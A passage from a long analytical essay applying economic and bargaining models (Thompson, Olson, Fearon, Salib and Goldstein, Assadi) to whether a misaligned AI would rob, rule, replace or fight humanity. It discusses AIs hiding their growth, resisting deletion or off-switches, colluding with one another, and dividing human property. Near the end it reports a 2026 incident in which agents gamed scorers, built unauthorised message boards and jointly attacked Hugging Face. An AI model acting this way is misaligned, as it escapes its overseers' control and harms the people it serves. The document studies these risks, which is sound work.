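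Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that people can move to territory run by a rival AI that takes less. The local AI can *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. Suppose stealing everything brings it 10 this year but only 2 in every later year, because people leave and take their productive capacity with them, while skimming brings it 6 every year. If the AI values each year at δ times the year before, stealing is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in total and skimming is worth 6/(1 − δ). Skimming is worth at least as much when δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6, so the AI will skim if it values next year at least half as much as this year (δ ≥ 0.5).

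The AI won't trade at all, because Thompson assumes that paying for zinc is worse for it than any kind of theft. Even when this arrangement works, AIs make the decisions and people choose which of them to live under, which is a fairly mild form of AI takeover. Medieval serfs had some of the same protection when they could run away to a town. People would lose it if the AIs agreed to send back anyone who left, or if every rival was just as greedy. They also couldn't take their land with them.

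In Thompson's third situation, one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles and rules a territory has a reason to leave its people something, since he can tax them again next year. As with skimming, people stop producing much if the AI takes everything, so a patient AI sets taxes low enough that they keep producing. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that if developers deliberately make AIs short-sighted to discourage them from seeking power, a powerful one could be more destructive. But an AI might also be short-sighted for other reasons, such as expecting its developer to replace it with a newer model in six months, which would give it little reason to care about next year's taxes.

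People in this world would be subjects with no vote and nowhere to flee, and they might be slaves. Thompson thinks a patient slave-owning AI would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raised output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. This reasoning gives the AI no reason to support people who are too old or ill to work. Owners' self-interest did not reliably protect human slaves either. On many Caribbean sugar plantations, owners worked people so hard that deaths outnumbered births, and bought replacements. An AI that could replace workers with machines would face a similar choice.

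Finally, Thompson gives the AI only one opportunity to take anything. It has no future taxes to protect, so it will steal whatever people have produced. People can respond by producing only enough for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait. Suppose the zinc is worth 6 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and the AI could gain 4 by leaving people alone and getting its materials elsewhere. It will pay if it values goods that arrive later at at least two-thirds of what they would be worth now.

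Thompson writes that people's welfare gets worse at each step, but his payoffs don't support this for the last step. If the AI is patient enough to pay in advance, people receive the full benefit of trade, which is their best outcome, whereas under the patient ruler they lose something every year. If the AI isn't patient enough, it leaves them alone at bare subsistence. That would be a catastrophe for most people, since more than half of humanity lives in cities, which depend on farmers growing more than they eat.

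Payment in advance also works only because Thompson leaves out some obvious moves. His AI can't threaten to kill people who refuse to work, as slave-owners did, or take back its payment after people deliver the zinc. People could reduce the risk of losing the payment by asking for something the AI can't take back, such as a cure for a disease, but they have no similar protection against being threatened.

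### When the land is worth more without people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is a reasonable summary of his model, but in every situation he analyses, the AI either gets its zinc from people or leaves them alone. It never has the option of removing people and using their land and energy itself, so the model can't show that an AI would reject that option.

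If an AI can replace people with robots, patience can make it more likely to choose conquest, rather than less. Suppose taxing people brings the AI 6 a year. It could instead spend 100 this year to remove them and build robots on their land, then collect 10 a year from next year onwards. A sufficiently patient AI would choose the robots, because the extra 4 a year would eventually exceed the initial cost.

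| Value of next year relative to this year (δ) | Taxing people forever | Replacing people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 890 |

The less patient AI keeps its human taxpayers because the robots take too long to pay for themselves, while the more patient one replaces them. With these numbers, the switch happens when δ is about 0.96. The worst outcome therefore doesn't require a short-sighted AI, only one that expects more from the land without people than with them and cares enough about the future to make the investment.

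Landlords in the Scottish Highlands made this calculation in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they evicted thousands of tenant families because sheep farmers would pay higher rents. Many of the landlords came from families that had held the land for generations, so their interest in it was about as long-term as that of Olson's settled bandit. The tenants could at least move to the coast, the cities or Canada. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to European settlers than the land Native Americans lived on.

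Thompson argues that human work could stay valuable because an AI that was better than people at producing zinc might still leave it to us and do something more important, such as designing spacecraft. *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* similarly suggests that an AI that wants to generate prime numbers might pay people to run its power stations. A commenter there answered with a story about two castaways on an island that has exactly enough food for two. Neither gains by killing the other, because each can do work that the other has no time for. But if one is an alien that can split into two copies of itself, and each copy works harder than the human, the alien gains by killing the human and giving the human's food to the second copy.

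The essay's author replied that the alien would hold back unless it was sure of winning without serious injury. That is a good reason for caution, but it means that the human's ability to fight now protects him, rather than his usefulness as a worker.

An AI would need people to run its power stations until robots could take over, so it might plausibly be a patient ruler in the early years. That could change suddenly. In a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek suggests that wages may rise with automation up to some threshold and then collapse. The value of human taxpayers to an AI ruler could follow the same path, in which case people's bargaining power might peak shortly before they lost it.

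An AI that needed nothing from people might not want to rob them, but it could still ruin the air or block the sunlight as a side effect of its projects. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But people can't pay an AI to stop unless they have something it wants, and he has assumed that it needs nothing they own.

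Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares an AI that leaves Earth this share, when it could collect all the Sun's light, to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, giving up $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, and he wouldn't pay that much for a biscuit he could buy for less elsewhere. Likewise, people could trade for their sunlight only by producing something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the same light. But the AI would lose so little by sparing Earth's sunlight that a slight fondness for people would be enough to make it do so. Yudkowsky accepts this, though he doubts that anyone knows how to build in such a fondness. A small chance that people could do serious damage before they lost would also be enough, if the AI recognised it, although human governments have often fought wars that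 left both sides worse off than a settlement would have.

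## Why war could break out even if both sides would lose by it

War harms even the winner. If two sides knew how a war would end, they could agree to that result in advance and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders so often fail to do this. His answer bears on premise 3, because a misaligned AI could gain more from a deal with people than from a war and still end up fighting them.

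### The range of peaceful deals

Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over something worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. The AI can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war, and humanity can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. The AI does better from any deal that gives it more than 60, and humanity does better from any deal that leaves it more than 20, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80 to war. The width of this range is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides would prefer to it.

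The result requires that the sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon thinks division is rarely the obstacle, because one government can pay the other, as the United States paid Russia for Alaska, or concede on another issue. An AI might prefer to gamble, though. If its goal required nearly all of Earth's energy, a partial share might be almost worthless to it, and it could prefer a 70% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed 75% share.

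Even when a peaceful deal exists, it may be a terrible one for people. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and its losses from fighting fall to 1, it can expect 98 from war, so peace leaves people at most 2. They would have to accept, since they could expect only 1 − 10 = −9 from fighting. People could improve their position only by making war riskier or more damaging for the AI. Each extra point of damage they could do to it would raise the most they could get from a deal by one point.

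### Secrets and bluffing

Two sides can fail to reach a deal because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose the AI still puts its chance of winning at 0.7, but people have a secret defence and put their own chance at 0.6. The AI won't take less than 60 and people won't take less than 50, which adds up to 110 when there is only 100 to divide.

The two sides could try telling each other how strong they are, but each would gain by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Some secrets also lose their value when the other side learns them. For example, an AI that planned to win by exploiting a flaw in military software couldn't prove its strength by revealing the flaw, because people would fix it.

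Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed that its army was strong, and revealing the war plan to convince them might have made the plan fail.

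A side can also hide how much a war would cost it. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that fighting would cost people 5 or 25. In the first case they would let the AI have up to 75, and in the second up to 95. If the AI demands 75, it always gets it. If it demands 95, it gets 95 half the time and a war worth 60 the other half, for an average of 77.5. The AI therefore does better on average by demanding 95, even though this brings an even chance of war and it knows there is a deal both sides would prefer. People can't prevent this by announcing that war would cost them little, because they would say so in either case.

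Secrets about military strength may explain fewer wars than this suggests. If such secrets often caused wars, a leader whose opponent refused to back down should conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis. Ordinary misjudgement, which his theory sets aside, may matter more.

### The commitment problem

Even when two sides have no secrets from each other, they can face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Courts and police enforce agreements within a country, but nobody could enforce one between humanity and an AI of similar strength.

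Suppose 100 is at stake this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year keeps both. Each side loses 10 by fighting. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this year but will rise to 0.9 next year.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it would leave people no more than 20. Peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to people, so they do better by attacking now.

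The AI can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from the war, so a deal that gave people 140 over the two years and the AI 60 would be better for both sides. But the AI would have to settle for 60 next year, when it could get 80 by fighting. It could promise to accept 60, but people would have no reason to believe that promise.

The outcome depends on how fast the AI grows. This table shows what people could get from peace over both years. It assumes the AI offers them everything this year, and next year either gives them the best terms it would have reason to keep or bargains as hard as it can.

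| AI's chance of winning next year | Peace on the best terms | Peace if the AI bargains hard | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 140 | 130 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 100 | 130 |

If the AI's chance of winning a war rises only to 0.5, people prefer peace however hard it bargains. At 0.7 they prefer peace only if they expect generous terms, and at 0.9 they prefer war whatever terms they expect. As Fearon points out, a declining side can have reason to fight because of the peace it would have to accept later, so people can prefer war even if they don't fear that the AI will attack them next year.

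In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had good reason to push further. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, though he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

A rising side can sometimes prevent such a war by limiting its own growth. If the AI in the example accepted a limit that kept next year's chance at 0.5, it could get nearly 70 from peace, compared with 50 from war. People would need a way to check that the limit was working, which is hard if the AI can improve its software in secret.

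Sometimes what one side demands would also make it more powerful. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. An AI that asked for one more data centre would put people in a similar position, because the data centre could help it win the next dispute.

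Surprise attacks create another commitment problem. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first, but only 0.5 if people did. Striking first is then worth 70 to the AI and 40 to people. That adds up to 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so no division can remove the temptation to strike first for both sides. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Even if they meet every day for years, they aren't safe, because the one who trusts the other may be killed before he can retaliate.

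He doubts that many wars have started for this reason alone. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. But an AI that could disable an opponent's computers in an hour might gain much more from surprise than any army could in 1914.

While an AI is weak, a "war" might consist only of its developer switching it off, which would do little damage and hardly count as war. The dangerous period would come when the AI was strong enough to resist and still growing stronger. A misaligned AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its growth until that period had passed.

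### Why people and AIs might bargain badly

*War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory is more useful for judging which conditions make war more likely, which is how the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses it in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He argues that secrecy and commitment problems would both be unusually severe between people and AIs.

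Goldstein considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around what people will do, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much more powerful systems because they would have as little need to bargain with us as we have to bargain with ants. The period his analysis covers could therefore be short if AI progresses as fast as Christiano expects.

Both sides would struggle to predict who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting how it would do in a war, and nobody has fought a war like this before. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons would be useless against the AIs. Researchers also understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

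Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty doesn't cause war if both sides are uncertain in the same way. But he expects them to disagree about their chances of winning, because they may analyse evidence differently and because human leaders may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. A leader who is sure of winning has no reason to compromise. Testing copies of the AI would correct a leader's overconfidence only if the AI didn't adjust its behaviour to the test.

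Goldstein also expects AIs to gain power quickly. More data and computing power have improved AI systems fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because the sides can't adjust their bargain a little at a time. However, steady progress can look like a jump on a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Self-improvement would be more serious, and people could hardly compromise by letting an AI improve itself a little, because even that would shift power towards it. An AI would face the same problem in accepting an off-switch, because doing so would weaken it in every later dispute.

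Human governments could face the same problem with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, argues that a country might attack a rival before the rival finishes building a superintelligence.

Goldstein thinks people and AIs would find it hard to limit a war once it began. He gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show it too.

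Human enemies often base that expectation on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary bombs. The economist Thomas Schelling called these *focal points*. Many of them work because both sides have something similar to lose. AIs might have no cities or civilians of their own, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of human cities and civilians. Data centres may also be inside human cities, where attacking them would mean killing people.

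Goldstein suggests better tests of AI abilities and limits on how fast those abilities grow, which follow fairly directly from Fearon's theory. Some of his other suggestions are riskier. He proposes giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. But this would also give them the secure headquarters that Karnofsky thought they would need for a takeover. Goldstein also wants AIs to reason more like people, so that both sides would judge their chances similarly, but to think very differently from one another, so that they would find it harder to unite. These aims conflict, because the more AIs resemble people, the more they are likely to resemble one another.

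### Letting AIs own property and sue

Another proposal is to make peace more valuable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that the law should do this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights without having to be conscious.

They start with what they expect to happen under present law. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company would like to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The law allows this, and the government would probably help if the AI resisted. The AI can foresee all of this, so it has a reason to disable people before they disable it. Salib and Goldstein give these illustrative payoffs:

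| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" here means permanently disabling the other side, which people could do by deleting or retraining the AIs. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding off. If people don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side chooses what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

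Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Forbidding people to delete them might help, but Salib and Goldstein think this protection would be fragile. Suppose it limited how badly people could exploit AIs, so that an obedient AI got 1,500 and people got 3,500. The AIs would prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and people would prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could no longer give the AIs more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. People could also withdraw the protection once it became inconvenient.

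A contract not to destroy each other would be useless as well, since there might be no court left after one side broke it. But courts could enforce small deals. People might give an AI some computing time, for example, in return for a new vaccine. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would discourage people from threatening to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. (A separate argument for AI property rights is that AIs would have a shared interest in keeping property secure.)

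In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack brings the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade, so 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack. They conclude that both sides would then prefer to keep trading.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between them today. In an experiment, randomly chosen Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings concern people of similar abilities, whose trading partners were not about to surpass them. Even between humans, trade doesn't always prevent war, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

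### Would the trades keep the peace?

Even in Salib and Goldstein's model, war is possible despite the gains from trade. A side that expects the other to attack expects to get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. Peace therefore requires trust, although less of it as trade becomes more valuable. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides a shared expectation of how the other will behave.

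The figure of 1,667 trades also assumes that distant trades are worth as much as immediate ones. Without that assumption, more trades would generally be needed, as Salib and Goldstein say, but in some cases no number would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, short of the 5,000 needed. This matters less if an AI makes thousands of deals a day, because it would have little reason to value each one much less than the last.

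The assumption that winning brings a fixed prize is harder to defend, because an AI that seized the world's land and computers could go on using them. If they brought it a payoff of 5 in the time one trade would have brought it 3, no number of trades would catch up. Whether an AI would prefer trade then depends on how much it could produce without people.

This is why the biggest objection is that AIs may stop needing to trade with us. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights wouldn't protect people who had nothing to sell, but they don't think this situation is inevitable. AIs might trade for resources that people own, at least until the AIs had acquired them. People might also stay better than AIs at some tasks, or at least keep a comparative advantage in them, but a comparative advantage guarantees neither a living wage nor protection from theft.

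The peace could also fail before people ran out of things to sell. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it. Expecting that, each would have a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by assuming that trade has no fixed end. An AI probably wouldn't know exactly when robots could replace its human suppliers, but it might have a good estimate, and the peace would become less secure as that date approached.

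Another objection is that rights would help AIs become powerful sooner by letting them save money and buy more computers. Salib and Goldstein reply that contracts make both sides richer, so people would have less reason to attack an AI that is gaining power or revoke its rights. They don't claim that rights are enough, and they also consider giving AIs legal duties. They argue that rights have to come first, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing to lose by breaking the law, and property would give it something to lose.

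This reply works only if trade adds more to the value of peace than it takes away by making the AI stronger. In the earlier two-year example, suppose that without trade the AI's chance of winning would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. The best peace would then be worth 140 to people, more than the 130 they could expect from war. Now suppose that trade next year is worth 3 to each side, but the computing power the AI has earned by then raises its chance of winning to 0.9. The best peace is now worth only 126 to people, so they would do better to attack. If the trade were worth 15 to each side, the best peace would be worth 150 to people, and a deal would be possible again.

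Paying AIs in something other than computing power might not avoid the problem, because an AI that can own property and make contracts could exchange almost any payment for more chips.

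## Whether rival AIs would hold one another in check

So far the bargaining has been between people and one AI. If there were many AIs, one that was considering an attack on people would also have to consider how the others would respond. They might defend people for fear of being attacked next, or they might join the attack and share the gains.

### Competition, law and small coups

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people need AIs to obey the law more than to share human values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mainly that the locals respect their property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves, he thought, people could prosper for a long time in a world they found very strange.

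In a 2023 blog post, Hanson added that people who run companies and governments already take more for themselves than owners and citizens would like, and sometimes seize control in a coup. He argued that competition keeps these losses tolerable, even though a large company can do far more than any individual. He expects AI-run ventures to be harder to control because AIs would be faster than people and culturally more distant. But he thinks people could lose two to four times as much as they do now and still get richer.

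Suppose people spread their savings evenly over 1,000 AI-run companies, and every year the AIs running 2% of them steal everything those companies own. Each investor would lose 2% a year, which a fast-growing economy would easily make up. But spreading savings protects investors only if the thefts are independent. If all the companies used copies of one model, a single flaw in its training could lead the AIs to rob all 1,000 in the same week.

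Hanson thinks a disaster would require one small venture to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. It would have to discover something extraordinarily useful, stop everyone else from using it and manage its own enormous growth, while its makers failed to notice that its aims conflicted with theirs. He accepts that this is possible but finds it very far from past experience. Farming and industry each transformed large parts of the world together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the others.

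*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that past growth rates are a poor guide to something new. It says that someone predicting what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York would study how bombs work rather than the history of economic growth. A commenter who takes Hanson's side answers that Hanson's critic can't use an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners missed its early growth, because the AI would become superintelligent only after that growth.

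Developers can miss a problem or fail to stop it even if no superintelligence is outwitting them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. They were still doing so in July, when they attacked Hugging Face.

### The fear of being next

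Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone if they could own property and earn wages themselves, which Salib and Goldstein also propose. The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on AIs having something to buy from people, but Assadi thinks peace could last under his proposal even if people did no useful work and lived on rents and dividends.

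He argues that if some AIs robbed people, every other AI would wonder who was next. AIs would then work and invest less, so even the thieves would find less to buy. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, when they have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a civil war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

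He also told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that Russia's industrial output fell by 80% and its grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole decline. And the Bolsheviks took property from people who were still producing things with it, which does more damage than taking it from people who produce nothing.

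A simple calculation shows how large the risk of later loss must be to deter AIs from taking people's wealth. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth and a group of equally rich AIs owns the rest. If the AIs took everything people had and shared it equally, each AI's wealth would rise from 1 − *h* to 1, as a fraction of what it would have if AIs owned everything. If the theft also created a probability *p* that the AI would later lose everything, its expected wealth would be 1 − *p*. The AI therefore gains from theft only if *p* is smaller than *h*.

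If people owned half of all wealth, an AI would hold back from seizing it only if it saw at least a 50% chance of ruin, but if they owned 2%, a 2% chance would be enough. The fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people best once AIs are much richer than people, which Assadi expects to happen anyway as AIs earn and invest more. It protects people least at the start, when they own nearly everything, although AIs would then also need people to run the power stations.

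Matthew Barnett thinks an AI will usually lose less by working within the law than by revolting, because a rebel would risk everything it owned in a fight against people and all the AIs that preferred the existing order. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that legal freedom would also give AIs less reason to deceive people. If an AI expects its developer to delete it for admitting to the wrong goals, it has a strong reason to hide them. If it had a bank account, it could pursue many odd goals openly. Assadi gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips, which could get a job and buy them.

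Filan asked Assadi why AIs that still did useful work would see themselves as similar to people who did none. Assadi answered that newer AIs will eventually make today's best ones obsolete, and the old ones will then live off their savings as people do. An AI that never expected to become obsolete might still worry that robbing people would frighten weaker AIs into going on strike.

Suppose the best AIs did 60% of the work and weaker ones did 40%. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first. He also thought small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple jobs, in which case the winners would have to build replacements for the models they had killed.

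All this protects people only if the other AIs see a robbery of people as a threat to themselves, which is the most doubtful step. In the 1530s Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. Other landowners did not stop investing for fear of being next, because they could see that the king was targeting monasteries and not landowners like them. Many of them bought monastic land from him and became keen defenders of their right to keep it.

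Having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one will rob people. If each of 100 independent AIs has a 0.5% chance of doing so, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. Filan worries that the first theft would leave the others with less reason to hold back. Assadi thinks AIs might police one another to prevent this. He guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery is roughly 5% to 10% if the world follows his advice, and perhaps twice that if it doesn't.

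### Property rights for AIs only

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as people don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Two AIs could agree never to touch each other's things without a deal, and leave people out of the agreement because people could offer little resistance.

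Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a city that legally belongs to mice. The mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people would end up with almost all the power, though they don't claim to know when the arrangement would collapse or what would replace it. They think a world in which slow, weak humans own nearly everything would be unstable for the same reason.

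The example is persuasive partly because the mice don't know they own a city, so they would never complain or hire a lawyer. A baby wouldn't either, but guardians mostly don't steal the fortunes babies inherit, because courts protect babies, and the judges were once babies themselves and may have children. People in a world of AIs would be more like the baby than the mice only if enough powerful AIs had some reason to enforce human claims, and Assadi thinks fear would be that reason.

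Assadi compares people living alongside superior AIs to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The seller knows nothing about Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't rob him. Assadi thinks AIs would keep trading with people at whatever level people could understand, as long as both started in the same legal system. He finds the closest parallel to the outcome people fear from AI in Tasmania, where British settlers shared no legal system with the inhabitants, who had been isolated for about 12,000 years. The settlers killed many of them and removed the survivors from their land.

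But Amazon has almost nothing to gain from an ice cream seller's cart, and the state that protects the seller is much stronger than Amazon. AIs might want people's land for their next thousand data centres, and in a world they controlled, no police force would be stronger than they were.

People could also keep their legal rights and still lose most of what they owned. Assadi argues that Andrew Jackson's government acted irrationally when it broke its treaties and expelled the Cherokees, because other tribes then had less reason to negotiate. He prefers the economics of Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, under which Native Americans would take up modern farming and need much less land. He told Filan that they might have needed only 10% of their land, and that the United States would have acquired the rest through partly forced sales. He doesn't claim that this would have been just.

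Rivals can even keep the peace among themselves by dividing up someone weaker. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria took all of Poland in three stages. They distrusted one another, and each wanted a share partly to keep the others from gaining too much. None of the three conquered the others, but Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

### Whether AIs could trust one another

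AIs that wanted to divide up human property would need to trust one another to stop there. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could establish this trust in ways that people can't. They might inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves to make their honesty easy to verify. Two AIs might supervise the construction of a third that represented both their interests, or perhaps fuse into one. People couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

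Assadi expects AIs to be better at this than people but doubts they would be perfect. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so an AI could have a complete copy of its rival and still not know what the rival would do next year. If two AIs built a successor together, one of them could hide a back door in it. And as Fearon showed, perfectly rational parties can fail to agree because they have secrets or can't commit to keeping a promise.

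Assadi also told Filan that merging minds seems pointless to him, because nobody uses the existing method of averaging two models. Developers do in fact average versions of a model to improve it. But those versions usually have a common origin, and averaging them is very different from reaching a fair compromise between two AIs with different goals.

If AIs learned to verify one another's honesty, people might benefit too. Anyone with one trustworthy AI could ask it to inspect the rest, though getting that first one would be the hard part.

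An AI might be unable to trust even its own helpers. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans considers an AI that wants to make paperclips and could build a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The first AI would face the same problem controlling its helper that people face in controlling AI, and the helper might take the resources it wanted for paperclips. The first AI might therefore decide not to build the helper.

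This is a good reason to doubt that every misaligned AI would rush to build something stronger than itself. It is a weaker reason if the AI can use copies of itself or improve its own abilities without changing its goals. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might also take the risk, since it would have little to lose.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that *collusion* between AIs against the people they are meant to serve would be fragile if people used diverse systems, restricted communication between them and gave them reasons to report one another's mistakes, because one honest system could then expose the others.

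Suppose each AI in a conspiracy has a 95% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, three AIs will all keep quiet 86% of the time, ten will 60% of the time, and 100 will only 0.6% of the time. But if the 100 are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 95%. The number of AIs therefore matters much less than how independently they decide. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as a single AI if they all work towards the same end.

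Copies of a model don't automatically work towards the same end, though. If each copy wants the world to contain more paperclips, they share a goal and none gains by betraying the others. If each wants a high score for itself, they could be rivals, just as identical twins can compete for the same job. Employees of competing firms at least have different bosses and pay, so they often have something to gain from exposing the other firm.

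### How the Hugging Face agents cooperated

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had separate tasks and separate scores, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. About 1,200 agents exchanged roughly 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a single unreleased OpenAI model and 5% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

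Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. One of them became an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that started with this organiser.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the group. Others acted as recruiters and sometimes put considerable pressure on agents near the end of their runs. These sacrifices may have been smaller than they seem, because some of the agents believed they had already disqualified themselves.

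Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that joining was unethical and outside their assignments, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. According to the version of the report posted on LessWrong, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but this didn't stop the others.

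This is strong evidence that copies from one developer won't reliably restrain one another, even when they have separate tasks and can see that something is wrong. It also shows how hard it can be to restrict communication, as Drexler recommends. But it isn't a test of his advice to use diverse systems, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model.

The attack is weaker evidence that copies share deeper goals. A working cheat would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent could have used it without leaving less for the others. The agents never had to divide up anything like land or computing power, where one agent's gain would be another's loss. Even so, the rules they invented to stop agents from interfering with one another's work sometimes broke down into conflict. One researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned in training to collaborate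 in certain cases, which could explain some of their behaviour.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the report's title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Because both models came from OpenAI, the incident doesn't show how they would have treated agents from Google or Anthropic. A rival company's agents might have joined in, reported the OpenAI agents, or wanted the scorer to catch them.

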